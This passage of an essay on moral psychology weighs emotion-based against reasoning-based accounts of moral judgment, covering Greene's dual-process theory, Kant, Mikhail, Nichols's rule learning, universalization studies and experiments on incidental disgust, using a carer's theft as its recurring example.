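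Quinlan and Cohen are right that researchers cannot infer a person's reasoning from a single answer. Greene calls judgments only *characteristically* utilitarian or deontological, which allows for exceptions, and Quinlan and Cohen acknowledge that proponents describe the theory with more nuance than their methods reflect. It is less clear whether the theory's evidence depends on the three assumptions.

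Some of the evidence for Greene's theory does not depend on how the answers are labelled. If the two answers are called A and B, as Quinlan and Cohen recommend, Greene's load experiment found that an extra task slowed answer A but not answer B. That result would be informative even if both processes made mistakes and some participants were guessing, because mistakes and guesses would blur the difference between the answers, not create it. The theory also predicted which answer would slow down. Defenders can therefore treat the labels as names for the answers and test claims about the processes by interfering with those processes. They would still have to show that the difference is reliable and rule out other explanations, such as people slowing down when they give answers they find harder to accept.

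Quinlan and Cohen claim that the theory is unfalsifiable, because no pattern of data would make its defenders give it up. This is hard to accept without qualification, since they also argue that experiments have contradicted the theory's predictions, and a theory compatible with any result cannot make a prediction that fails. Greene acknowledged that his prediction about reaction times failed. The charge does fit his response, which was to keep the theory and suggest that an additional process might explain why utilitarian answers aren't slower. Similarly, when an experiment finds no effect, a researcher can always say that the dilemmas failed to arouse enough feeling, because the theory does not specify in advance which dilemmas will.

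The theory is also vague about how the two processes compete. If whichever process finishes first determines the answer, the feeling should not slow down people who approve of pushing. They would answer as soon as they had compared the outcomes, and the feeling would usually come first. If people wait for both processes to finish, the conflict should delay deontological answers too. Greene needs a mechanism in which conflict slows one answer more than the other, but he has not described it in enough detail to yield numerical predictions. Quinlan and Cohen make the same complaint about Cushman's version. Its learning equation is precise but does not specify how to weigh a stored value of −0.89 for pushing against a forecast of four more survivors.

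Quinlan and Cohen prefer a single-process theory called *psychological value theory*, which Cohen developed with colleagues. On this theory, people assign a value to the lives at stake, but their sense of it varies from moment to moment. They gather evidence about which option is worth more until it reaches a threshold, and then choose. They answer quickly and consistently when the values are far apart, but slowly and with more mistakes when the values are close. Quinlan and Cohen say that this model explains over 90% of the variation in people's choices and response times in their experiments. The model is more precise than Greene's theory, but the 90% figure comes from the model's own developers.

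The model attributes the difference between the switch and footbridge cases to a bias. When the act is pushing someone, people start out closer to the threshold for doing nothing, so they need more evidence before they will act. This account allows exact predictions, but it does not explain why pushing produces the bias. A sentimentalist can suggest that people are biased against pushing because they find it horrifying. If so, people who lack that feeling should be less biased, as Greene would also predict.

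## How reasoning could produce moral judgments

Rationalists have to explain how someone can conclude from the facts about an act that it is wrong, without a feeling supplying the last step. Immanuel Kant and Lawrence Kohlberg gave the best-known older explanations. Later rationalists have proposed more detailed mechanisms and dropped the requirement that people be aware of using them.

### Kant and Kohlberg

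Hume allowed that reason can tell people how to get what they want. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant argued that people can also discover, by reason alone, a requirement that applies to them whatever they want: to act only on principles that they could will everyone to follow. Applied to the carer, the test goes roughly like this:

1. State the principle she acts on, perhaps "I will take money left in my care whenever nobody will find out".
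2. Imagine a world in which everyone acts on it.
3. Ask whether she could still get money this way in that world, and whether she could consistently want to live there.

Kant discussed a very similar case in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788). A man holds a deposit whose owner has died and left no record of it. Kant argued that if everyone kept such deposits, nobody would make them. Likewise, if every carer took whatever she could take unnoticed, patients would stop leaving money within reach. The carer's principle therefore fails the test even though this patient never misses the money.

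Hegel objected that a world without deposits involves no contradiction. Such a world is a problem only for someone who already thinks that people should be able to own things and entrust them to others. A Kantian can answer that the contradiction lies in the carer's own plan, since she relies on a trust that would not exist if everyone acted as she does. This reply answers Hegel, but it makes the theft look like a kind of inconsistency, when most people would say that she wronged the patient. Kant's other formula, that we must never treat people merely as means, fits that complaint better, but it also raises the question of why reason alone should require it.

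Kant thought that recognising the moral law produces a feeling of respect for it, so the feeling results from the judgment rather than causing it. He also thought that ordinary people use the law as a standard without being able to state it, an idea that later rationalists have developed much further.

Kohlberg proposed a theory of how explicit moral reasoning develops. He gave people dilemmas, most famously one about a man who steals a drug to save his dying wife, and sorted the reasons they gave into six stages. In the carer case, someone at the first stage might say that the carer will get into trouble, and someone at the third might say that a good carer wouldn't do it. At the fourth stage people appeal to the law, and at the fifth to an agreement that patients and carers both have reason to keep. At the sixth they look for a principle that everyone could accept. Kohlberg thought that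 people move up when they face conflicts that their current way of reasoning can't settle.

But people at all six stages can condemn the carer, so their stage does not explain their verdict. Kohlberg scored people on what they could say, so his theory is vulnerable to Haidt's charge that people make up their reasons after reaching a verdict. Scoring them this way may also have led him to underestimate children. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, point out that later researchers found a sophisticated moral sense in young children, and even in infants who cannot yet talk.

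### Reasoning that people do not notice

Researchers try to detect unconscious reasoning by looking at patterns in people's verdicts instead of asking for their reasons. They write short stories that differ in a single respect and compare how people judge them. In such studies, people condemn a woman who poisons a colleague's coffee on purpose much more than one who mistakes the poison for sugar. They also judge actively causing a death more harshly than letting it happen. May and Kumar note that participants in one such experiment could not always identify the features that had influenced their judgments.

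In *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, May (2018) argues that people need not believe a principle for their verdicts to follow it. Someone who knows that the shop closes on Sundays and that today is Sunday will conclude that it is closed, without having any belief about the rule of logic that justifies the step. But May does not count every unconscious process as reasoning. When a door swings open, the visual system still represents it as rectangular, though its image on the retina changes shape. The person believes the door is rectangular because she sees it that way, without inferring its shape from beliefs about angles. So moral judgment is inference only if people derive their verdicts from beliefs about the act, such as the belief that the carer knew whose money it was.

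Unconscious reasoning can be bad reasoning. May and Kumar describe experiments in which Daniel Batson and colleagues asked people to assign a pleasant task either to themselves or to a stranger. Many chose to toss a coin in private, and around 90% of these gave themselves the pleasant task, so a good many must have ignored or fudged the result. Yet they rated their choice as more moral than did people who had taken the task without tossing a coin. May and Kumar treat this as inference driven by a wish.

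### Mikhail's moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, modelled his theory on Noam Chomsky's account of language. English speakers can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical, though few can state the rule it breaks. In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), Mikhail proposes studying moral knowledge the same way. As the critical essay *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* explains, the theory needs principles that mechanically generate people's intuitions and assign a structure to each case, not just a list of those intuitions.

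On this theory, someone who hears about the carer goes through several steps without noticing them:

1. She describes the act and its circumstances. The carer picked up some banknotes, they belonged to the patient, and he had not agreed to part with them.
2. She works out the causal structure. Because of what the carer did, the patient has less money and the carer has more.
3. She works out the intentional structure. The carer meant to keep the money, and the patient's loss was part of her plan, not an accident.
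4. She applies a rule. An act with this structure is theft, which is forbidden unless something justifies it.
5. She finds no justification and concludes that the carer did wrong.

The theory easily accounts for variants of the case. If the patient had asked the carer to buy his groceries, the first step would give a different result, and no rule against theft would apply. The patient's failure to notice makes no difference, because the rule applies whether or not the victim is distressed. Mikhail can also explain why people distinguish the switch case from the footbridge case, since only the push uses someone as a means.

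Greene attributed that difference to emotion, but Nichols and Mallon (2006), in *Moral dilemmas and moral rules*, found a parallel difference in versions of the dilemmas that gave people little to get upset about, such as breaking one teacup to save five. This is good evidence that the pattern does not require a strong emotional reaction, though emotion may still play a part when the victim is a person. The means principle also has weaker support than Mikhail's theory requires. In a meta-analysis, May and Adam Feltz found that people judge harm used as a means only slightly more harshly than harm caused as a side effect.

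Mikhail thinks the basic principles are innate, arguing that children grasp distinctions nobody teaches them. In *Early ethics*, Jean-Tron, Garduño-Espinosa and colleagues (2026) looked for two of the principles in 75 Mexican mothers and their children, aged three to six. To make the dilemmas suitable for children, they replaced the trolley with a ball that would hurt people but not kill them.

| How the character can save five children from the ball | Mothers who would act | Children who would act |
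|---|---|---|
| Divert it towards one child | 83% | 65% |
| Open a hatch remotely so that one child falls in its path | 60% | 55% |
| Push one child into its path | 23% | 45% |

The first two rows differ in whether the injured child is a means of stopping the ball, and the last two in whether the character has to touch the child. The researchers found both principles in the mothers' answers and neither in the children's. Nativists can reply that an innate capacity may take years to mature, as puberty does. The children's percentages are also in the same order as their mothers', so a larger study might have found a weaker version of the same pattern. Still, the result does not support the claim that children have these principles before they have had much chance to learn them. Touching the child mattered more to the mothers than using the child as a means, which a defender of Greene could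 easily explain.

### Learning a rule from a few examples

Shaun Nichols, whose earlier theory traced moral rules to feelings, now argues that children learn the rules by a kind of statistical reasoning. May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols’s Rational Rules*, illustrates the main idea with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides. She picks one, rolls it twelve times without showing it to you, and reports a number below six every time. Any of the dice could have produced this result, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if she had used the ten-sided one. The result is about 460 times more likely with the six-sided die than with the ten-sided die.

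Statisticians call this the *size principle*. When two hypotheses both fit the evidence, the narrower one gains support with each new example. Suppose that a narrow rule forbids 4 types of act and a wide rule forbids the same 4 and another 4. If each example is a random violation of the true rule, any particular one has a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the wide one. For three examples that fit both rules, the probabilities are

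- narrow rule: (1/4)³ = 1/64
- wide rule: (1/8)³ = 1/512

The examples therefore favour the narrow rule by 8 to 1. A child who began by thinking the two rules equally likely should be about 89% confident in the narrow one. But a single example of an act that only the wide rule forbids would eliminate the narrow one.

Nichols uses this to explain why people distinguish doing from allowing. Adults mostly correct children for what they do, such as taking a sister's sweets, and seldom for failing to stop someone else. Those examples fit both a rule against taking things and a wider rule against letting anyone's things be taken. By the size principle, the child should infer the narrower rule. She will then condemn the carer, but not necessarily a colleague who saw the theft and kept quiet.

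Nichols, Kumar and colleagues tested the idea in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* by teaching adults unfamiliar rules. According to the blog post *Learning social rules* (2016), people who saw examples of someone causing a bad outcome applied the rule to other ways of causing bad outcomes, but not to failing to prevent them. The size principle alone can't fully explain why people did this even after a single example, because with the sizes above, one example favours the narrow rule by only 2 to 1.

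Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, suggest that because most rules people learn are about what they do, they expect the same of a new rule. Similarly, if you open several bags of marbles and each contains only one colour, you will expect the next bag to contain only one colour too, and you can infer which colour from a single marble. People might instead be born with this expectation about rules, and an experiment on adults cannot easily distinguish these explanations.

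The case of the patient who never notices is a problem for this account. Children mostly hear about thefts that somebody noticed, so the size principle favours a rule against taking what the owner will miss over a broader rule against taking what belongs to others. The narrower rule would not condemn the carer. Nichols could say that adults supply the missing example when they tell children that it is still stealing if nobody finds out. He could also say that children never seriously consider such an odd rule, but then something other than the size principle determines which rules they consider.

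May raises a more general worry, that the learner's evidence consists mainly of what parents and society condemn. A child whose society forbids stealing only from fellow villagers will correctly infer that rule. Nichols can say that the child reasoned well, but not that she found out what is wrong with theft. People can also learn from what happens when they follow a rule. *Learning from outcomes shapes reliance on moral rules versus cost–benefit reasoning* (Maier, Cheung and Lieder, 2025) reports four experiments in which 2,328 people faced realistic dilemmas where a moral rule and a comparison of costs and benefits favoured different choices. They saw the consequences of each choice before making the next. Over 13 choices, people moved towards whichever way of deciding had produced better results. This kind of learning does not rely only on what others condemn, but people must be able to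 recognise a better result.

Others doubt that people follow the statistics closely. Fu (2023), in *Do we have a unified moral faculty?*, agrees with Nichols that people acquire moral norms through general learning rather than an innate moral faculty, but denies that they learn in the way his statistical theory describes. According to May, Nichols still thinks emotions are essential to normal human moral judgment, though they play only a small part in this theory.

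### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Levine and colleagues propose that when no familiar rule covers an act, people judge it by *universalizing*, or asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. This differs from asking what would happen if everyone did it. Society would collapse if everyone became a dentist, but everyone is already free to become one and few people want to.

The researchers tested this with "threshold problems", in which an act is harmless if a few people do it and disastrous if many do. In their main story, twenty people on holiday fish in a lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. If fewer than three use it, nothing bad happens, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out. John wants to use the hook, and he knows that nobody else will.

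Their model compares two imagined worlds. In one, nobody feels free to use the hook. In the other, everybody does, and so the *n* people who want to use it go ahead. If U is how well things go overall, the probability that someone judges John's act acceptable is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ[U(0) − U(n)] + β))

Here τ is how strongly the difference between the worlds affects the verdict, and β is any general leaning towards disapproval. With τ = 1, β = 0 and U(0) = 0, the probability of approval is 88% if giving everyone permission would make things slightly better (U(n) = 2), and 12% if it would make things worse by the same amount (U(n) = −2).

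In the first comparison, the researchers varied how many of the other holidaymakers wanted to use the hook. In one version none did, and in the other all 19 did but had decided against it because they were worried about the fish. John's act has the same actual consequences in both versions. Participants might have disapproved in the second because they took the others' restraint as a sign of a local norm. So in another experiment everyone else refused to use the hook out of commitment to traditional methods, and the researchers varied only whether widespread use would harm the fish.

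A third experiment examined whose welfare counts. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if everyone used it. Even then, he would lose nothing himself, and his plan would still work.

| What differed between versions | John's act acceptable if permission for all would do harm | John's act acceptable if it would not |
|---|---|---|
| How many others want the hook | 44% | 76% |
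| Whether widespread use harms the fish | 51% | 93% |
| How many others want the motor oil | 42% | 71% |

The tour boat result shows how this differs from Kant's test as some of his followers interpret it, in which a principle fails if universal adoption would defeat the agent's own purpose. John would still achieve his purpose if everyone adopted his principle, but people disapproved anyway, apparently because of what would happen to the fishermen.

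Levine and colleagues do not claim that everyone reasons like this. When they varied the number of interested people across six versions of the story, 55% of participants always approved of John's act and 18% always disapproved. Only the remaining 27% changed their verdicts in the way the model predicts. In three of the experiments, the researchers also excluded between 39% and 50% of participants for failing control questions. The exclusions were reasonable, because someone who doesn't believe that the others will leave the hook alone may simply be predicting a disaster. But they also mean that the results describe only people who can accept a rather artificial story.

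The researchers also tested children aged four to eleven with a story about a boy who wants a stone from a path for his collection. They were more likely to object if all the other children in the story wanted stones too, even though none of them would take one. The effect was small, and about 80% of the children who heard both versions gave the same answer to each. The result still counts against Kohlberg's view that people reason this way only as adults, and usually only after studying philosophy.

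Universalizing is probably not the main reason people condemn the carer's theft. The theft does resemble a threshold problem if we count only what people feel, because a single unnoticed theft upsets nobody, while a general freedom to steal from patients would destroy their trust in carers. But if people condemned her mainly for that reason, they should relent on learning that no other carer is tempted, which seems unlikely. When Levine and colleagues asked people to explain why ordinary harms such as hitting are wrong, 90% accepted that someone got hurt, and 52% accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad". Universalizing is probably more important for acts like John's, where people have no ready-made rule.

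Working out what would happen if a rule collapsed can also be extremely complicated. *How do People Universalize?* uses the example of a queue, where each person's behaviour depends on what she expects everyone else to do, and compares several simplified ways people might imagine what would happen. Whichever they use, the calculation needs a value for each outcome, and a sentimentalist will ask where those values come from.

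### Whether conscious reasoning changes verdicts

Joseph Paxton, Leo Ungar and Joshua Greene tried in 2012 to show that reflection affects moral judgment. They gave people three puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. One asks how much a ball costs if a bat and ball together cost $1.10 and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. People tend to say ten cents, but the answer is five. Some participants did the puzzles before judging three dilemmas, including the footbridge, and the rest did them afterwards. Paxton and colleagues expected the puzzles to make people more reflective and so more willing to accept harm that saves lives.

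In a student project at Stanford, *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, Pereira (2024) repeated the experiment and collected the results of earlier attempts. Participants rated the harmful act from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). The last column gives the difference between the groups in standard deviations.

| Study | Puzzles first | Dilemmas first | Difference (d) |
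|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues, 2012 | 3.77 | 3.25 | 0.43 |
| Attie and Knobe, 2017 | 3.19 | 2.99 | about 0.13 |
| Fereday, 2019 | 3.54 | 3.66 | −0.08 |
| Pereira | 2.74 | 2.96 | −0.18 |

Only the original difference was statistically significant, and just barely. Paxton and colleagues found the effect again in 2014 with a different dilemma, but in very few people. Pereira at first seemed to confirm a second finding, that among people given the puzzles first, those who solved more of them were more accepting of the harm. But the correlation was no longer significant when he excluded one participant who had finished the whole survey in 95 seconds.

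These failures count more against Greene's view that reflection favours utilitarian answers than against rationalism. Solving a puzzle about a bat and ball doesn't give a person a reason to push a man off a bridge. Jean-Tron and colleagues also mention three experiments by Ng and colleagues, with a total of 917 people, in which thinking about reasons made participants more sensitive to moral norms but no more sensitive to consequences.

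Giving people an argument is a better test. In their second experiment, Paxton and colleagues presented the story of Julie and Mark with either a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument made people more accepting than the weak one, but only if they had to think for a couple of minutes before answering. If their verdicts had depended on revulsion alone, the quality of the argument should have made no difference. However, this was a single experiment, and it needs the same scrutiny as the first.

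Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer reported a much larger experiment in 2020. They assigned 1,332 students in university philosophy classes to study the ethics of either eating meat or giving to charity. Each group read an article, could watch a video, and discussed the topic for 50 minutes. Afterwards, 43% of the meat group agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of the charity group. The researchers also had campus food receipts for 495 of the students. The share of larger purchases that included meat fell from 52% to 45% in the meat group and stayed at 52% in the charity group.

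An effect of 14 percentage points on opinion and 7 on purchases is impressive for one class, since people eat meat out of long habit and have a motive to defend it. This counts against the idea that moral argument is only for show, but it does not show which part of the class had the effect. Some students may have followed the argument, while others may have been upset by the video or influenced by classmates they liked. Haidt's model allows for persuasion in all of these ways.

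May thinks that people also change their minds when they notice that their judgments are inconsistent. His example, in a review of Nichols, is the rapid change in American attitudes to gay people across age groups and religious denominations. Many people had relatives or friends who came out, and found that they could not respect, say, a daughter's relationship while condemning others just like it. This is plausibly moral reasoning, and statistical rule learning doesn't seem to explain it. But the parents could also have restored consistency by rejecting their daughter, and their love for her is surely part of why most of them didn't.

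### May's case for inference

The positive part of May's general argument is that moral verdicts follow people's beliefs about what an act brought about, whether the agent meant it, and how directly she was involved. People form these beliefs with the same abilities they use to work out consequences and infer mental states when no moral question arises. May concludes that moral judgment is mostly inference applied to moral questions.

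The negative part of May's argument is that feelings are neither sufficient nor necessary for a moral verdict. To show sufficiency, sentimentalists would need cases in which a feeling alone leads someone to condemn an act. Anger at a thief is not such a clear case, because it comes with the belief that he had no right to the money, and either might explain the verdict. May therefore regards experiments on incidental disgust as the best test, and he thinks they fail to show that feelings alone make people moralize an act. Against necessity, he argues that psychopaths also have deficits in attention and learning, so their moral deficits may not result from missing emotion. He also cites a study by Zachary Horne and Derek Powell, which found no strong correlation between people's automatic moral judgments and the emotions they experienced.

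The positive part of May's argument establishes less than he wants, because sentimentalists since Hume have accepted that people work out intentions and consequences before they judge. May knows this and describes his evidence as a presumptive case that sentimentalists have to overturn, though it is debatable whether they should bear that burden. We know that people infer that the carer meant to keep the money. The claim that they also *infer* that she did wrong goes further, and a sentimentalist could likewise demand evidence for it.

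May also sets a demanding standard for his opponents. A feeling might contribute to many verdicts without being sufficient for any of them or necessary for all of them. May would accept this, since he argues only against the view that moral judgment needs feeling in a way that other judgments do not.

### Where the reasoning starts

Suppose Ann says that the carer did wrong because the patient lost something that was his. If Beth asks why his loss matters, Ann may have no further reason to give, just as the man in Hume's example can't say why he hates pain. Inference has to start from some beliefs, so sentimentalists can accept every mechanism described so far and still maintain that feeling supplies those beliefs. Prinz, for example, holds that basic moral beliefs rest on emotions or on dispositions to have them.

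May offers rationalists two replies. They can deny that moral thinking has foundations. On this view, people adjust their beliefs until they fit together, or keep giving reasons without reaching a final one. Alternatively, rationalists can accept that there are basic moral beliefs but deny that feelings have to support them.

A consistent egoist is a problem for the first reply. A carer might believe that only her own losses matter and adjust all her other beliefs to match. Her beliefs would be coherent, yet she would see nothing wrong with the theft. To count her as mistaken, a rationalist has to give some weight to the belief that the patient's loss matters before checking how well it fits with other beliefs. Kant would have said that her view fails by the standards of reason itself, but his argument for this is one of the most disputed in philosophy.

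The second reply is stronger. Arithmetic also has starting points, but nobody concludes that it rests on feeling. The regress shows that people must accept something without inferring it, but not that what they accept depends on an emotion. The mechanisms above suggest alternatives. On Mikhail's theory, people are born with the principles, and on Nichols's, they learn them from what adults condemn. Levine and colleagues assume that people prefer a lake with fish in it.

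Sentimentalists can question each alternative. Adults who condemn theft must have got their view from somewhere, and people might prefer the lake with fish because they care about the fishermen. Hume's argument that moral judgments move people also has some force here. Someone who sincerely thinks the patient's loss matters will usually be a little reluctant to cause it, while accepting an axiom brings no such reluctance.

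May concedes part of this, allowing that feelings might be necessary for normal moral development and for moral motivation. The belief that the patient's loss matters could then have begun in childhood sympathy but now contribute to a moral judgment without any sympathy.

The same question arises for May's android, which he thinks would probably need goals or desires as well as reasoning. If it needs a goal before other people's losses can matter to it, then its starting point did not come from inference alone. May can reply that a goal is not an emotion and that the android could pursue it without feeling anything, though Hume would have called such a goal a calm passion.

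## Experiments that induce emotion

To test whether emotion affects moral judgment, experimenters induce an incidental emotion in some people, chosen at random, and ask everyone to judge the same stories. A bitter drink, for example, can disgust someone without telling her anything about the carer in a story. If she then judges the carer more harshly than she otherwise would have, the disgust must have affected her verdict, because the facts she had to reason from were the same.

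Experimenters usually induce disgust because, unlike anger, it can occur without a belief that someone has done wrong. Landy and Goodwin (2015) point out in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* that insects and decaying corpses disgust people even when nobody has broken a rule.

Incidental disgust might make people condemn a wrong more severely, or condemn something they would otherwise have thought innocent. Prinz thinks a negative feeling toward an act is enough for a moral judgment, so he needs evidence of the second effect.

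### Disgust at a word

Wheatley and Haidt (2005), in *Hypnotic Disgust Makes Moral Judgments More Severe*, hypnotised people to feel a pang of disgust whenever they read a particular word, and to forget the instruction. The word was "take" for half the groups and "often" for the rest. Participants then read short stories about wrongdoing, each with two versions that had the same meaning. For instance, a congressman either "will take bribes" or "is often bribed".

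The researchers analysed only participants who had forgotten the instruction given under hypnosis, 45 of 64 in the first experiment and 63 of 94 in the second. After the first experiment, assistants offered everyone cookies, using the word "take". Participants hypnotised to find that word disgusting took about half as many as the others.

Participants rated each act from 0 to 100. The table shows the average ratings without and with the disgusting word.

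| Story | Experiment | How disgusting | How wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six wrongs | 1 | 43 → 68 | 65 → 74 |
| All six wrongs | 2 | 51 → 60 | 70 → 73 |
| Stealing library books | 1 | 26 → 55 | 69 → 71 |
| Stealing library books | 2 | 26 → 46 | 70 → 66 |
| Student council (no wrong) | 2 | 2 → 21 | 3 → 14 |

Overall, people judged the acts more harshly when the story contained their word, although in the second experiment this difference was significant on only one of two statistical tests. The library thief is one of the characters most like the carer. People found his theft much more disgusting when their word was present, but hardly any worse morally. Ratings for a single story are not very reliable with so few participants, but these suggest that people can feel more disgust at a theft without condemning it more.

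In the student council story, which became the most famous, a student named Dan chooses discussion topics that will appeal to both professors and students. Wheatley and Haidt expected people to overrule their disgust, but the average wrongness rating rose, and one participant wrote that Dan seemed to be "up to something". Several philosophers have since cited this result as evidence that disgust can make people condemn an innocent act.

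May (2014), in *Does Disgust Influence Moral Judgment?*, replies that a rating of 14 out of 100 is still close to "not at all morally wrong". He calculates from an earlier draft of the paper that only about a fifth of the disgusted participants rated Dan above 15, and only two rated him above 65. May accepts that disgust made the ratings more severe, but he finds no evidence that it typically changed verdicts from "permissible" to "wrong".

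### Smells, a dirty desk and a bitter drink

Wheatley and Haidt studied only people who are easy to hypnotise. In *Disgust as embodied moral judgment*, Schnall, Haidt and colleagues (2008) used a different source of disgust in each of four experiments: a bad smell, a disgusting room, a memory of something revolting and a film clip. May reports average ratings of 3.75 without the smell, 3.15 with a mild smell and 3.18 with a strong one, on a seven-point scale where lower numbers mean stronger condemnation. The smell made people harsher, but the strong smell had no greater effect than the mild one.

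In the other three experiments, disgust affected only people who pay close attention to their own bodies. Among these people, for example, those who sat at a sticky desk with old food nearby judged more harshly than those at a clean desk. In a pilot study, putting an arm into a gooey substance had no effect on participants' judgments. Schnall and colleagues suggested that participants discounted their disgust because its source was so obvious.

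That explanation does not easily fit the largest of the well-known effects, because the participants almost certainly noticed where their disgust came from. In 2011 Kendall Eskine, Natalie Kacinik and Prinz gave 57 people Swedish Bitters (a bitter herbal digestive), fruit punch or water, and asked them to judge Wheatley and Haidt's stories. They excluded three people who guessed the hypothesis. The 15 who had drunk the bitters judged the acts more harshly than the water group did, by 1.09 standard deviations, and more harshly than the punch group did, by 1.22.

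### What all the studies show together

Landy and Goodwin combined 50 experiments on incidental disgust, 19 of them unpublished, with about 5,000 participants in total. Disgust made moral judgments harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.19).

To see how small this is, imagine picking one disgusted participant and one control participant at random. If ratings in both groups follow bell curves of the same width, the probability that the disgusted person judges more harshly is

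P = Φ(d / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. For d = 0.11, this gives Φ(0.078), or about 53%. If disgust had no effect, the figure would be 50%. For the original comparison between bitters and water, it would be about 78%.

Even 0.11 may be too high. The average was 0.17 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones, which suggests that researchers found it easier to publish positive results. Small published studies also tended to report larger effects than large ones, which would happen if small studies with weak results had gone unpublished. Landy and Goodwin used *trim and fill*, a method that estimates how many such studies are missing and adds estimates of their results. It added ten studies, and the published average fell to −0.01.

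This correction assumes that the imbalance comes from missing studies, but small studies might have used more effective ways of inducing disgust. The corrected estimate has a confidence interval from −0.12 to 0.10, so a very small effect remains possible. An experimenter would need about 1,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.11.

Some experiments may also have induced more than disgust. Someone who has to work at a filthy desk may be angry with the experimenter, and a film of a drug addict searching a filthy toilet may make viewers disapprove of him. In either case, people would start the task disapproving of someone. Landy and Goodwin therefore treat 0.11 as an upper limit.

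The effect on judgments of acts that were not wrong at all, which is the effect Prinz needs, was somewhat larger, at 0.21. But this figure comes from only 13 experiments, with the same possible confounds, and the unpublished ones showed no significant effect.

### Repeating the bitter drink

In the meta-analysis, taste and smell had larger effects than pictures or memories, so it remained possible that they influence moral judgment. Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues (2020) therefore repeated the drink experiment in *Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*. They combined eleven studies from five universities in the United States and three in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, with 1,137 participants.

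The bitter drink certainly disgusted people, who rated it 5.8 out of 7 for disgust, compared with 2.0 for the sweet drink and 1.4 for water. Their average wrongness ratings, out of 100, were very similar:

| Drink | How wrong |
|---|---|
| Bitter | 70.7 |
| Water | 68.9 |
| Sweet | 71.3 |

Ghelfi and colleagues averaged the effects across the eleven studies and found no significant difference between the bitter group and either the water group or the sweet group. In a regression on all the individual participants, the bitter group did judge significantly more harshly than the water group, by about three points, but not more harshly than the sweet group. If disgust were responsible, the pleasant sweet drink should not have had the same effect as the revolting bitter one. Ghelfi and colleagues suggest that any effect may come simply from drinking something with flavour.

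Disgust does not explain the gap between the bitter drink and water, even among participants who had no idea of the hypothesis. The gap was larger in this group, and a defender could say this is because many other participants saw through the experiment and corrected for their disgust. But the sweet drink produced an average of 72.2 in the same group, almost the same as the bitter drink's 72.4, compared with 67.9 for water.

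Other experiments have not established when disgust affects moral judgment. Some researchers found that it affected only judgments of "purity" violations, such as deviant sex, but Landy and Goodwin found no such difference overall. *Scents of right and wrong* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found almost the reverse in 36 adults, who judged harm more harshly when exposed to a fishy smell than to a strawberry one, but did not judge impurity differently. *Effects of Experienced Disgust on Morally-Relevant Judgments* (Olatunji, Puncochar and Cox, 2016) had people put a hand in imitation vomit, ice water or room-temperature water, and in the first study the ice water led to the harshest judgments. Because the effect appears under different conditions in different studies, chance is a plausible explanation. The ice water result also suggests that ordinary discomfort may affect moral judgment as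 much as disgust does.

### What a small effect would mean

Even if incidental disgust does make verdicts slightly harsher, this would not show that feeling makes a verdict a moral one, because things unrelated to morality can have the same effect. May cites an experiment by Simon Laham and colleagues in which people read several stories about wrongdoing, some in a hard-to-read font. They rated the same act 7.54 out of 10 for wrongness when it appeared in a clear font after three stories in a difficult one, and 8.70 when the fonts were swapped. That difference seems roughly as large as those in the disgust experiments, but nobody concludes that difficulty in reading is part of moral judgment.

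It is also unclear what a higher rating means. Someone whose rating rises from 65 to 74 may think the act is worse, or she may only be more confident that it is wrong. Either way, she would have condemned it without the disgust, and the experiment does not explain why.

The results count against the claim that any passing feeling substantially changes people's moral verdicts. They also weaken arguments that moral beliefs are unreliable because irrelevant emotions distort them. Most of the experiments induced disgust, however, so they provide much less evidence about passing anger, which might be more likely to affect a verdict on a thief.

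### Feelings about the act itself

Sentimentalists can accept that incidental disgust has little effect and still hold that integral emotion produces moral verdicts. Someone who sniffs milk to check whether it has gone off relies on her sense of smell, but a smell from the drains need not mislead her. Similarly, a hearer might condemn the carer out of anger at what the carer did, yet be unaffected by a disgusting drink.

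Integral emotion is harder to study because it is difficult to change without also changing what people believe. An experimenter could make the hearer less angry at the carer by saying that the patient had agreed to give the carer the money, but this would also give the hearer a reason to withdraw the verdict.

Landy and Goodwin describe a study in which Edward Royzman and colleagues tried to set two integral emotions, disgust and sympathy, against each other. People read about someone who could prevent serious harm only by committing incest. If the stronger feeling determines the verdict, people who felt more disgust than sympathy should have opposed the incest. But their verdicts depended more on which choice they thought would do less harm. This is evidence that the stronger feeling doesn't simply determine the verdict, though people's feelings may also have influenced which choice they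 thought was less harmful.

Experiments with drinks and smells also reveal very little about how people learn to make moral judgments. If Nichols's earlier theory is right, a participant could apply a rule against theft that she learned with feeling as a child, regardless of what she had just drunk in the laboratory. To test the developmental claim, researchers would have to study people whose emotions were abnormal while they were growing up.

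### Changing emotion with a drug

A drug might change how strongly people react to an act without changing the facts of the story. In 2010 Crockett and colleagues gave healthy volunteers citalopram, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity in the brain, and asked them to judge dilemmas like the footbridge case. After taking it, people were more likely to call the harmful act forbidden, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. This is closer to a test of integral emotion than giving people a bitter drink, because the drug seemed to change how they responded to the harm itself.

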